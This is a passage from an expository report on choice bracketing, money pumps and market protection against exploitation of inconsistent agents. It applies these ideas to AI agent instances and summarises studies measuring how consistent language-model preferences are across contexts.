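Together, these choices give an even chance of $1,046 or $1,146. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of $1,048 or $1,148, which is $2 better for the same risk. If the certain payments were closer to $45 and $1,049, the loss would be closer to $4, the difference between the two risk premiums.

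This person made no mistake in either decision and has a stable attitude to risk. Training a model to apply the same preferences in every conversation would therefore not remove this kind of loss. If two instances each made one of these choices, their owner would be $2 worse off, even if both followed the owner's attitude to risk exactly.

### The exception

Narrow bracketing is harmless for an agent whose risk premium stays the same when the same sum is added to every payoff. Among expected-utility maximisers, this requires constant absolute risk aversion. A standard example is the utility function u(x) = −e^(−rx), where x is money and r is a positive number that measures caution. Adding a sum c to every payoff multiplies every utility by the same positive number, e^(−rc), so the ranking of the options stays the same. Independent gains and losses elsewhere don't change this agent's best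 choice either, so it loses nothing by ignoring them. An agent that maximises its average payoff also loses nothing, because its risk premium is always zero.

The exception is narrower when the gambles depend on the same events. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that the Dutch book theorem then applies, and that any narrow bracketer who doesn't choose by average payoff can end up with a dominated combination. This matters for an owner whose instances trade in the same market, where one piece of news can affect all their holdings. If the owner told every instance to choose by average payoff, they might all buy the same shares. That combination would not be dominated, but it might carry far more risk than the owner wants.

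Giving each instance some information about the others helps, though it may not be enough. Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider an agent that gives some weight to the combined outcome and some to each separate choice. Unless its risk aversion is constant, even a tiny weight on the separate choices can lead it to a dominated combination in some pair of choices. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study people who sort their several sources of income into groups and consider the risks within each group together. They show that larger groups make it easier to avoid dominated results. By analogy, an owner could group the instances with the largest or most closely related risks and leave the others isolated.

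### What people chose

Rabin and Weizsäcker tested the example in a London laboratory, on 190 people who were mostly students, and in a survey designed to represent the American public. Some participants saw the two decisions as separate choices on the same sheet or screen. Others chose among the four combinations, with the payoffs already added up.

| Setting | Stakes | Chose A with D when shown separately | Chose A with D when shown combined |
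|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Up to £10, real | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory | Up to £10, hypothetical | 34% | not tested |
| Laboratory | Up to £1,000, hypothetical | 54% | not tested |
| US survey | Up to $1,000, hypothetical | 66% | 6% |

Using real money made no significant difference at small stakes. The most informative result is that fewer people chose A with D when the researchers added up the payoffs. This suggests that almost nobody wanted that pair, and that people chose it because they hadn't combined the two decisions.

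Showing participants the total payoffs did not always solve the problem. In another pair of decisions, participants could accept or refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. They also chose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and taking the second gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The opposite choices gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Half of the participants chose the worse combination when they saw the decisions separately, and 29% still chose it when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

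They estimate that 89% of people bracket narrowly, but the estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman (2020) add in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that this kind of experiment can show that people fail to combine their decisions, but can't test whether narrow bracketing describes what they do instead. In their own experiments, participants divided budgets between investments, between other people, or between made-up goods. Each task had several parts, and only the total counted. The choices of 40–43% of participants fitted narrow bracketing, those of 0–15% fitted full attention to the total, and many fitted neither pattern exactly. Ellis and Freeman then classified each participant by the model that best predicted their choices, which made 73% narrow bracketers and 14% people who considered the total.

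These participants had enough information to work out the combined result. An isolated instance of a model doesn't, so it has to bracket narrowly unless its instructions describe the other decisions. We therefore can't use the human results to predict how often AI agents will choose dominated combinations, which depends on the agents' attitudes to risk and on which decisions they face.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that damaging pairs of decisions exist for people, but they do not measure how often such pairs arise in life or how much people lose from them. They note that somebody who makes enough varied decisions needs only one bad pair among them to end up with a dominated result overall. They also estimate that the typical survey respondent could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair, with gains and losses ranging from −$1,550 to $2,500. But that pair would be chosen to cause the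 loss, and people might never face one as bad in ordinary life.

### Chance and selection

Inconsistent choices can lose far more money when an adversary chooses the pairs of decisions than when bad pairs occur by chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that an owner's agents make 1,000 pairs of decisions. Each pair has a 2% chance of being bad, and each bad pair wastes $40, as in the travel example. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $40 = $800. If an adversary could choose all 1,000 pairs and made every one bad, the loss would be $40,000.

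The adversary makes the loss 50 times larger because only one pair in 50 is bad by chance. If one pair in a million were bad, the owner would lose 4 cents on average by chance, but the adversary could still take $40,000. So an owner may reasonably ignore a rare inconsistency as long as nobody can select the offers. Losses also grow with the number of pairs, so at the original rate of 2%, the owner would lose $800,000 over a million pairs even without an adversary.

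Selection matters much less when an agent's preferences are circular and its holdings carry over from one context to the next. Suppose the agent holds A, B or C, and each day a market offers to swap it for one of the other two, chosen at random, for a fee of 1 unit. With the preferences described earlier, the agent always prefers exactly one of the other two to the item it holds, so it accepts half of the offers on average. Every three swaps return it to the item it started with, so it completes the circle about once every six offers and loses 3 units each time. The dean from the original money pump needs only three offers, because he makes only ones the agent will accept. An agent that ranked the items consistently would pay for at most two swaps, reach its favourite, and stop.

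Incidental differences in wording can have a similar effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 82 models in a vote where they could not communicate and the outcome for the group depended on how many of them chose an option. The models saw the same problem in two logically equivalent wordings. They chose Option B in 4.3% of responses when the wording emphasised the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% when it was more cooperative.

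A company's instances could face a vote like this in which choosing B uses resources and B succeeds only if at least half of them choose it. If half of the instances received each wording, about 37% would choose B at these rates, so B would fail and the resources would be wasted. Giving every instance the same wording would probably avoid this, because almost none would choose B under one wording and enough would choose it under the other for it to succeed. The experiment used only hypothetical votes, so it shows how far wording can move the total, not that any company has lost money this way.

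### When nobody values the total

If the two bookings in the travel example are for strangers, the assistant may have served both well. One traveller might value an hour at $80 and take the train, while the other values an hour at $5 and refuses the flight. The opposite choices would have lowered the total fare by $40, but neither traveller would have preferred the result.

The assistant could still have served the travellers badly. If both value an hour at $30, the one on the train has overpaid by $20 and the other has missed a saving worth $20. But each mistake would have lost that traveller the same $20 even if the other conversation had never taken place. Neither traveller gains anything if the assistant becomes consistent by making the same mistake with both.

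Inconsistency across contexts therefore wastes nothing in this way when the contexts serve different principals and nobody values the total across them. The swaps of A, B and C also waste nothing when three unrelated owners each want the trade that their instance makes.

Different principals may still use resources that belong to one party. Suppose an AI company pays for its assistant's computing time. In one conversation, the assistant uses ten minutes of computing to save a user one minute. In another, it refuses to use one minute of computing to save a different user ten. The opposite choices would have saved the users nine more minutes in total and used nine fewer minutes of computing. A company that cares about the total time it saves its customers would consider the assistant's choices wasteful, though the first user, who would have lost a minute under the opposite choices, might disagree.

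## When do traders exploit an inconsistent agent, and when does competition protect it?

An inconsistent agent can suffer the losses described so far even when every seller charges the usual price. A trader who notices the inconsistency may be able to take more if the agent has no other traders to go to. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of someone who thinks that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. Competing shops sell apples to everyone at the same price, so the mistake costs him nothing extra. If he thinks that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him far more.

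Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market, consumers whose preferences change over time never fall for a Dutch book, a series of trades that leaves a person with strictly less than she started with. This holds even if a consumer is quite wrong about what she will choose later. The theorem applies to time-separable preferences, meaning that what a consumer has on one day does not affect how much she values having something on another.

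### One trader or several

Laibson's example covers three days, which we can call Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A consumer starts with 3 units of food for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday, or (3, 2, 1) for short. If she eats c₁, c₂ and c₃ on the three days, her preferences are:

- On Monday, she wants to maximise ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃). The logarithm makes each extra unit on a given day worth less than the one before.
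- On Tuesday, she wants to maximise ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On Monday she cares equally about Tuesday and Wednesday, but on Tuesday she cares half as much about Wednesday as about Tuesday. She is naive, meaning she doesn't expect this change. We can compare bundles of food with a simpler score that gives the same rankings, which is c₁ × √(c₂c₃) on Monday and c₂ × √c₃ on Tuesday.

Suppose only one trader deals with her. On Monday, he offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) in exchange for (3, 2, 1). Both bundles score about 4.24, so she accepts, and he keeps 0.17 units. On Tuesday, she has 1.46 units each for Tuesday and Wednesday, which scores about 1.76. He offers 1.84 for Tuesday and 0.92 for Wednesday, which scores the same, and keeps another 0.16. She ends up with less food each day than if she had refused both offers.

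If several traders compete, none of them can keep a margin, because a rival would offer her slightly more. She can then swap food between days one for one. On Monday, she chooses (3, 1.5, 1.5), the best way to divide 6 units according to her Monday preferences. On Tuesday, she divides the remaining 3 units into 2 and 1, so she ends up with (3, 2, 1), the allocation she started with.

| Stage | One trader | Competing traders |
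|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After Monday's trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After Tuesday's trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Total food | 5.67 | 6 |

One-for-one swaps protect her in this example because they keep the total at 6 units, so she can't end up with less on one day unless she has more on another. This argument assumes prices stay the same from day to day. Laibson and Yariv's theorem is more general because it covers an economy in which everyone's trades determine the prices.

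An observer who saw only her market purchases might not notice that her preferences had changed, because someone who always maximised ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃ would make the same purchases at any fixed set of prices. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show that such a match can protect a consumer in a market even when her preferences are not time-separable. Their condition is that she would consume the same amounts whether or not she foresaw the change in her tastes, and that some unchanging preferences would also lead to those amounts. They note that people with changing tastes are generally vulnerable to Dutch books unless some such condition holds.

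Foresight protects her even from the single trader. If she knows that she will always want twice as much food on Tuesday as on Wednesday, she can judge his Monday offer by the bundle she will end up with, which has the form (c₁, 2x, x). She accepts only if this bundle scores at least as well as (3, 2, 1), which requires c₁ × x to be at least 3. The bundle that meets this condition with the least total food has c₁ = 3 and x = 1, which is what she already has, so the trader can't make a profit.

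### Successive selves as contexts

The Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday selves are like three contexts in which one model acts. Each self has its own preferences, and none can control what a later one chooses. But Monday's self passes its food on to Tuesday's, so the selves are linked by chaining, unlike isolated instances of a model. Tuesday's self can also see what Monday's self left, and a careful Monday self can predict what Tuesday's will do. A model instance usually can't do either, so it is closer to the naive consumer.

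In the theorem, the selves also trade in a market where sellers compete, but many of an AI system's dealings lack such competition. If a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund that the policy rules out, no rival customer offers the shop better terms. The theorem is more relevant to instances that buy standard goods from many suppliers. Even then, the equivalent of time-separability may not hold, because what one instance buys can change the value of what another buys. For example, a printer is worth less to a company if another instance buys ink that doesn't fit it.

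### Competition can leave every self worse off

Laibson gives another example, in which nobody exploits the consumer. She has the same preferences but starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). If she is naive and the market is competitive, she trades to (3, 1.5, 1.5) on Monday and to (3, 2, 1) on Tuesday. This is not a Dutch book, because she still has 6 units in total and has half a unit more for Monday. But she regrets the result, because each of her selves prefers the original bundle.

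| Self | Score of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Score of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Tuesday | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Wednesday | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Foresight does not help her. If she made no trade on Monday, Tuesday's self would still divide the remaining 3.5 units two to one, into about 2.33 and 1.17. Monday's self would score that result at only 4.12. She prefers to eat 3 units immediately and leave 3, so she still arrives at (3, 2, 1).

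She could avoid this by committing on Monday to the original plan, but Laibson lists several obstacles. She has to foresee the problem, and the contract has to allow for unexpected events without letting a third party undo it. If she makes a mistake, an irreversible contract may be worse than none.

Inconsistency can therefore do harm even without an exploiter. Whether an AI system's owner would count this as harm depends on what the owner values. An owner who cares only about the total has lost nothing, because it is 6 units before and after. An owner who wants to keep 1.5 units in reserve for Wednesday has lost a third of that reserve. A rule that no instance may spend the reserve would act as the commitment, and the owner can impose it from outside, which the consumer's Monday self can't easily do.

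### Fees and wrong expectations

The theorem assumes that trading is free. Yariv and Laibson (2004) considered markets with transaction costs in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper. They found that Dutch books then become plausible, but only for people with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour.

We can see why if each trade in the (3, 2, 1) example carries a fee of 0.05 units, just enough to cover the traders' expenses. The naive consumer still wants both trades, because each improves her position by more than the fee. On Monday she moves to (2.975, 1.4875, 1.4875), and on Tuesday she ends with (2.975, 1.95, 0.975). She has less on every day than she started with, although no trader has made a profit. A consumer with foresight would see that the two trades lead back to her original allocation minus the fees, so she would decline them.

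An AI system could lose money in the same way if one instance orders chairs, another exchanges them for a different model, and a third swaps them back. Competition between couriers keeps delivery charges low but can't reduce them to zero.

Competition would also limit what the dean could charge the academic with circular preferences, although Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't cover preferences that form a cycle at a single moment. Rival deans could undercut the $20 fee, and enough of them would push it down to the cost of the paperwork. The academic might still keep ending up back where he started, but he would pay less each time.

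### Prices that the buyer doesn't see

Competition protects buyers less well when they overlook part of the price. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018) reviews models in which a firm can add a charge that naive customers ignore when they decide to buy. In the simplest case, competition still protects these customers, because firms competing for them lower the visible price by as much as they earn from the hidden charge.

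Laibson's example of a bank shows how competition can protect naive customers and how that protection can fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that an account costs $100 a year to run and the bank can collect $60 in fees that naive customers don't expect. If every customer is naive, competition pushes the advertised price down to $40, and everyone pays $100 in total. Suppose instead that half the customers know about the fees and avoid them with effort worth $10. The bank then collects an average of only $30 in fees per customer, so it must advertise a price of $70 to break even. Naive customers pay $130 in total, while the others pay $70 plus the $10 worth of effort.

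A rival might try to win customers by charging $100 with no extra fees. Naive customers would think this more expensive than the first bank's $70. If the rival explained the fees to them, they would do better to stay at the first bank and avoid the fees, at a total cost of $80. The rival therefore gains nothing by explaining, which Laibson calls the curse of education. Heidhues and Kőszegi add that fierce competition may give firms a strong reason to make hidden fees harder to notice.

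Hidden prices are a particular risk when an agent chooses a product in one context and pays the later charges in another. Laibson describes a printer that cost $29.99 with cartridges included, when a replacement set of cartridges also cost $29.99. At 500 pages a month and 10 cents a page, four years of printing would cost about $2,400. If one instance of a purchasing agent compares printers and another orders ink, the first could choose the cheapest printer without seeing the ink costs that make up most of the bill.

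Evidence from online auctions suggests that competition among buyers doesn't correct this kind of mistake. Laibson reports that Hossain and Morgan (2003) ran 80 auctions on eBay with randomised shipping charges. Average revenue, including shipping, was $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14 when it cost $3.99, so bidders lowered their bids by only $1.39 on average. In a later experiment with 76 iPod auctions, an extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by an estimated $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, and still raised it by $0.66 when the charge appeared at the top of the page.

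### Why more sellers may not lower the price

Confusion about quality can also keep prices above cost. In a model Laibson describes, buyers make random errors in judging each seller's product and choose the one that seems the best value. A buyer who overrates a product will pay more for it, so each seller can charge more than its costs. Adding sellers increases competition but also gives each buyer more products to overrate.

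The result depends on how the errors are distributed. The table gives the markup (the price minus the cost) as a multiple of the markup with ten sellers. Uniform errors are equally likely to take any value within fixed limits. Normal errors follow a bell curve, so large ones are rare but always possible.

| Number of sellers | Markup with normal errors | Markup with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
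| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.00001 |

If the errors are normally distributed, even a million sellers would reduce the markup by only about two-thirds. The markup is also proportional to the size of the errors, so sellers profit from making their products harder to compare.

This lets sellers profit from random variation between runs of a language model. Unlike someone running a money pump, a seller who charges a little more doesn't need to know which instances will overrate the product, as long as some do. The owner pays the extra on each purchase separately, so isolating the instances doesn't prevent the loss.

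### How much could a trader take from real shoppers?

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimated how much money an arbitrageur, someone who profits from differences in price, could have taken from households. They used two years of checkout records from 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city, and grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods.

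Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1 in one month, and the prices are reversed in the next. A shopper buys 3 coffees and 1 tea in the first month, then 1 coffee and 3 teas in the second, spending $7 each time. In each month, she could have bought the other month's basket for $5, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other, which is inconsistent. An arbitrageur who bought each basket in the month when it cost $5 and sold it to her in the month when it cost $7 would make $4. Her money-pump index is that profit as a share of the $14 she spent, or about 29%.

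In the grocery data, 396 of the 494 households made at least one set of conflicting choices. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. The index measures the size of a conflict when one occurs. Conflicts were rare, with a median of two per household among the 325 pairs of periods that the researchers could compare.

Even these figures may overstate the inconsistency. The records gave shelf prices, but shoppers sometimes used coupons and paid less. When Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could account for the conflicts, they couldn't reject that explanation for any of them. Their test is conservative by design, so it may miss some real inconsistency. A low index doesn't prove that preferences are consistent, either. When they simulated shoppers who divided their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 made conflicting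 choices.

Echenique and colleagues study an imaginary arbitrageur and take no position on whether real ones drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount a trader could extract as a useful measure of how far someone departs from maximising a stable utility function, but that amount isn't a forecast of what the person will lose.

The index does help explain what makes inconsistent purchases costly. Echenique and colleagues consider a household that uses one set of preferences for some purchases and another for the rest, much like a model whose preferences depend on the context. The amount at stake is roughly the change in prices multiplied by the difference in what the household buys. Suppose one instance of a purchasing agent buys 10 cartons of brand A at $10.10 when brand B costs $10, and another buys 10 cartons of brand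 B when the prices are reversed. If each had bought the other brand, their owner would have the same 20 cartons for $2 less. If both brands had cost $10 throughout, the same choices would have wasted no money.

### Do people learn from being exploited?

No arbitrageur traded with the grocery shoppers, but some experimenters have run money pumps on people. They start from a pattern called preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a pair of bets used in several experiments. One offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both pay about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet, then ask for more money to sell the riskier one. In an early experiment with real payoffs, 32% of responses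 followed this pattern and 5% followed the opposite one.

Anyone with this pattern is open to a money pump. Suppose a participant prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $3, but would choose the safer bet. The experimenter sells them the riskier bet for $5, trades it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3. The participant has lost $2 and has no bet.

Berg and colleagues did this with real money in 1985. Participants chose between six pairs of bets and set a price on each bet, then did it all again. In one group, the experimenters ran the pump on every reversal after the first round. Braga reports these averages:

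| Group | Reversals per person, first round | Reversals per person, second round | Price gap, first round | Price gap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third among the exploited participants and by about a tenth among the others. The price gap also shrank in both groups, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. The exploited group started with more reversals, which may have made a larger fall more likely. After one round of losses, these participants still reversed their preferences 1.6 times on average.

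In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), participants had more opportunity to learn because they repeated the same tasks, and those whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through the losing trades each time. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that these participants quickly learned to give answers that left nothing to exploit, and applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. A later experiment found a similar effect when researchers only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples, without making participants lose real money.

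People in these experiments could learn because they remembered what had happened to them. An isolated instance of a model begins each conversation without memory of earlier ones, so a trader could use the same trick in the next one unless the developer changed the model or its instructions.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday markets from the experiments. They argue that obvious money pumps outside the laboratory are mostly confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. A purchasing agent could similarly refuse any trade its owner hadn't asked for.

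Loomes and colleagues also tested whether repeated markets make people more consistent when nobody runs a money pump. The gap between people's buying and selling prices for the same thing shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not fade in the same way. This may be because a mistake loses money in a market only if it leads to a bad trade. Someone who values a mug at $3 but bids $5 for it in an auction loses nothing if the price reaches $6, so they have no reason to change their bid. If the price stops at $4, they overpay by $1 and may bid less next time. Competition can therefore protect an inconsistent agent without making it consistent, so the agent could still be exploited if it later has to deal with a single trader.

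## How inconsistent are current language models across contexts?

How much an inconsistent agent can lose depends on how badly its choices conflict. Researchers measure this in language models by asking related questions in separate conversations, so that no answer can influence another. Repeating a question word for word tests for random variation. Changing only the wording, the language or the order of the options tests whether the answer depends on framing. Researchers can also test consistency between judgments by asking different questions whose answers should fit together, such as what someone would pay for each of two flights and what discount would make that person switch.

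### Prices that no single valuation explains

An AI agent that books travel has to turn a description of someone's tastes into prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether six models do this consistently. They gave each model a description of a person and asked for the most that the person would pay for an item, such as a flight. They also gave it two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good.

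The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model estimates the person would pay at most $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. A costs $300 and B costs $450. The person would gain $100 by buying A and $50 by buying B, so B would have to be $50 cheaper to be as good a deal. If the model's other answer is that B could cost $20 more and still be as good a deal, the person should buy A according to the first answer and B according to the second.

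Ford and colleagues asked language models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked each question 15 times, always in a new conversation, and averaged the answers to remove most of the random variation. They then gave each item the value that best fitted all the averages and measured the remaining error. Five of the models failed this test on all nine sets of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. In the table, the error is a percentage of the typical price, and the last two columns cover 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question.

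| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Answers disagreed | Answers favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
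| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Most of the disagreements were about amounts and would not have changed the recommendation. GPT-5.5's answers disagreed in 40 of the 48 comparisons but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one. Claude Opus 4.8's answers clearly favoured opposite offers in six. Qwen had the largest error on hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied so much that 15 repetitions were too few to tell inconsistency from noise.

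The researchers also checked whether differences in value add up. If B is worth $30 more than A, and C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. The sum differed from the direct answer in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model, but these gaps were generally smaller and rarely changed which offer ranked higher.

The test assumes that a dollar matters equally to the person no matter how much they have already spent, which isn't true of someone on a tight budget. It also has no human baseline. People sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on another, which is a similar conflict, so a human travel agent might fail the same test.

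### Consistent rankings within one kind of question

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found far more consistency in a simpler task. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, giving only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. They asked each question in a separate session, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

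One study tested transitivity on sets of three portfolios. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were always transitive. Seven more were transitive at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was lowest at 85.7%. Every model also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both.

Consistency is easy in this task because each option is only two numbers. The researchers could read the internal scores of seven models. For these models, a formula that subtracts a risk penalty from expected return explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one portfolio to another. An agent that follows one such formula exactly can't have circular preferences.

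The transitivity scores also leave out inconsistency caused by the order of the options. Many models favour an option because of its position in the list, so Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and combined the results. When they offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same letter almost every time. This does no harm when the options are identical, but a purchasing agent normally sees its options in only one order, so the order could decide which of two almost equally good products it buys.

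Buchanan and Foster also tested framing by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should not affect the choice between the original two. They scored each comparison from 0 to 1 as 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds between the original two change, so 1 means no effect. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed about 15-fold. Which portfolio a model preferred was more stable than how strongly it preferred it, so the extra option would mainly change the choice when the first two were close.

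### How a transitive agent can still be inconsistent

High transitivity in one task is compatible with the results on prices, because transitivity concerns only which option is better, not by how much. An agent might value A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $100 more than C. Its ranking is transitive, but the amounts conflict because the first two differences add up to only $20.

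A trader could exploit this conflict:

| Trade | Item held | Money gained or lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | none | $0 |
| Agent pays $90 to swap C for A | A | −$90 | −$90 |
| Trader pays $12 to swap A for B | B | +$12 | −$78 |
| Trader pays $12 to swap B for C | C | +$12 | −$66 |

The agent accepts every trade and loses $66. Its preferences are circular once we include the money, although it would pass any test that covered only its preferences between items.

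A model's preferences can also be transitive within each of two question formats but inconsistent between them. It might rank three flights A, B, C when it states maximum prices, and C, B, A when it compares offers. The model would score 100% for transitivity in each format, but a trader who could choose the format of each question could reverse its preference between any two flights by switching formats.

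### Several rankings in one model

Transitivity is also lower when the options are harder to compare. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders, using four wordings.

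The researchers tested whether one ranking plus random variation could explain the models' answers. They reasoned that if a model with one noisy ranking chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 60%, it should choose A over C in at least 70%. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

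Chawla and colleagues propose that a model acts as if it had several consistent rankings and drew one of them for each answer. The combined answers can then be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, just as a company board's majority votes can be circular even when each member is consistent. When DeepSeek-R1 14B was asked about city size, its main ranking put Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st out of 50. Two other rankings, which together accounted for about 41% of answers, put it third. A user who asked twice could therefore get answers based on very different rankings of Denver.

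Allowing for several rankings often improved predictions of answers the researchers had held back, especially about moral dilemmas and half-lives. But several rankings can't explain all of the inconsistency. For Gemma 4 31B, the method selected a single ranking in three of the four tasks, even though the earlier test had ruled out a single noisy ranking in those tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

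### Wording, language and position

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make in particular situations. It tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, followed by specific scenarios. The rate at which a model favoured a principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

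Some of these differences come from framing. When GPT-4.1 played a man called Peter, it chose a very attractive partner who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the higher earner. It gave compatibility as the reason and did not mention that the character's sex had changed.

Other differences are not clearly inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to steer a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It refused to steer into two people to save five, which the researchers count as a departure from its principle. But someone can consistently accept trading one life for five and reject trading two for five, so the averages probably overstate how inconsistent the models were.

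Changing the language of a question is a better test, because translation should leave the options the same. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money six models would accept for putting up with an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language raised the amount in nearly every case, by up to a hundredfold. Differences in the cost of living don't seem to explain this, since French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often led to much higher amounts than English ones. A company that runs a model in several languages could therefore pay very different amounts to save the same hour of staff time.

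In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts required the money by a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum in 47–53% of these cases. Its choices depended on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. When the prompt gave no deadline, the same model's choices stayed stable after the researchers swapped the order.

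Of the 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, met the deadline in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed when the deadlines were longer. This test checks whether a model's choice can achieve a stated goal, which is easier than keeping prices consistent across many questions. A model could do well on it and still have the conflicts that Ford and colleagues found.

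The same researchers measured how much models prefer money now to money later. A common formula values a delayed payment at its amount divided by 1 + k × days, where a larger k means less patience. Their human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 today. The models' k was below 0.005, so they would value the same payment at more than $86. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small Qwen model less patient and a larger one more patient. An owner who turned on such reasoning in only some contexts could therefore get different levels of patience from the same model.

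### Do answers to the same question vary more as models improve?

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than consistent bias. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks in science, general knowledge, programming and safety, collecting at least 30 answers to most questions. For the programming tasks, they compared which automated tests each attempt passed.

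Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, because harder questions need more reasoning. But among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning still had higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

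Averaging several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. With o4-mini, combining twice as many answers roughly halved the variance. Averaging is less useful for an agent that sends an email or makes a payment, because it can't undo the action and try again.

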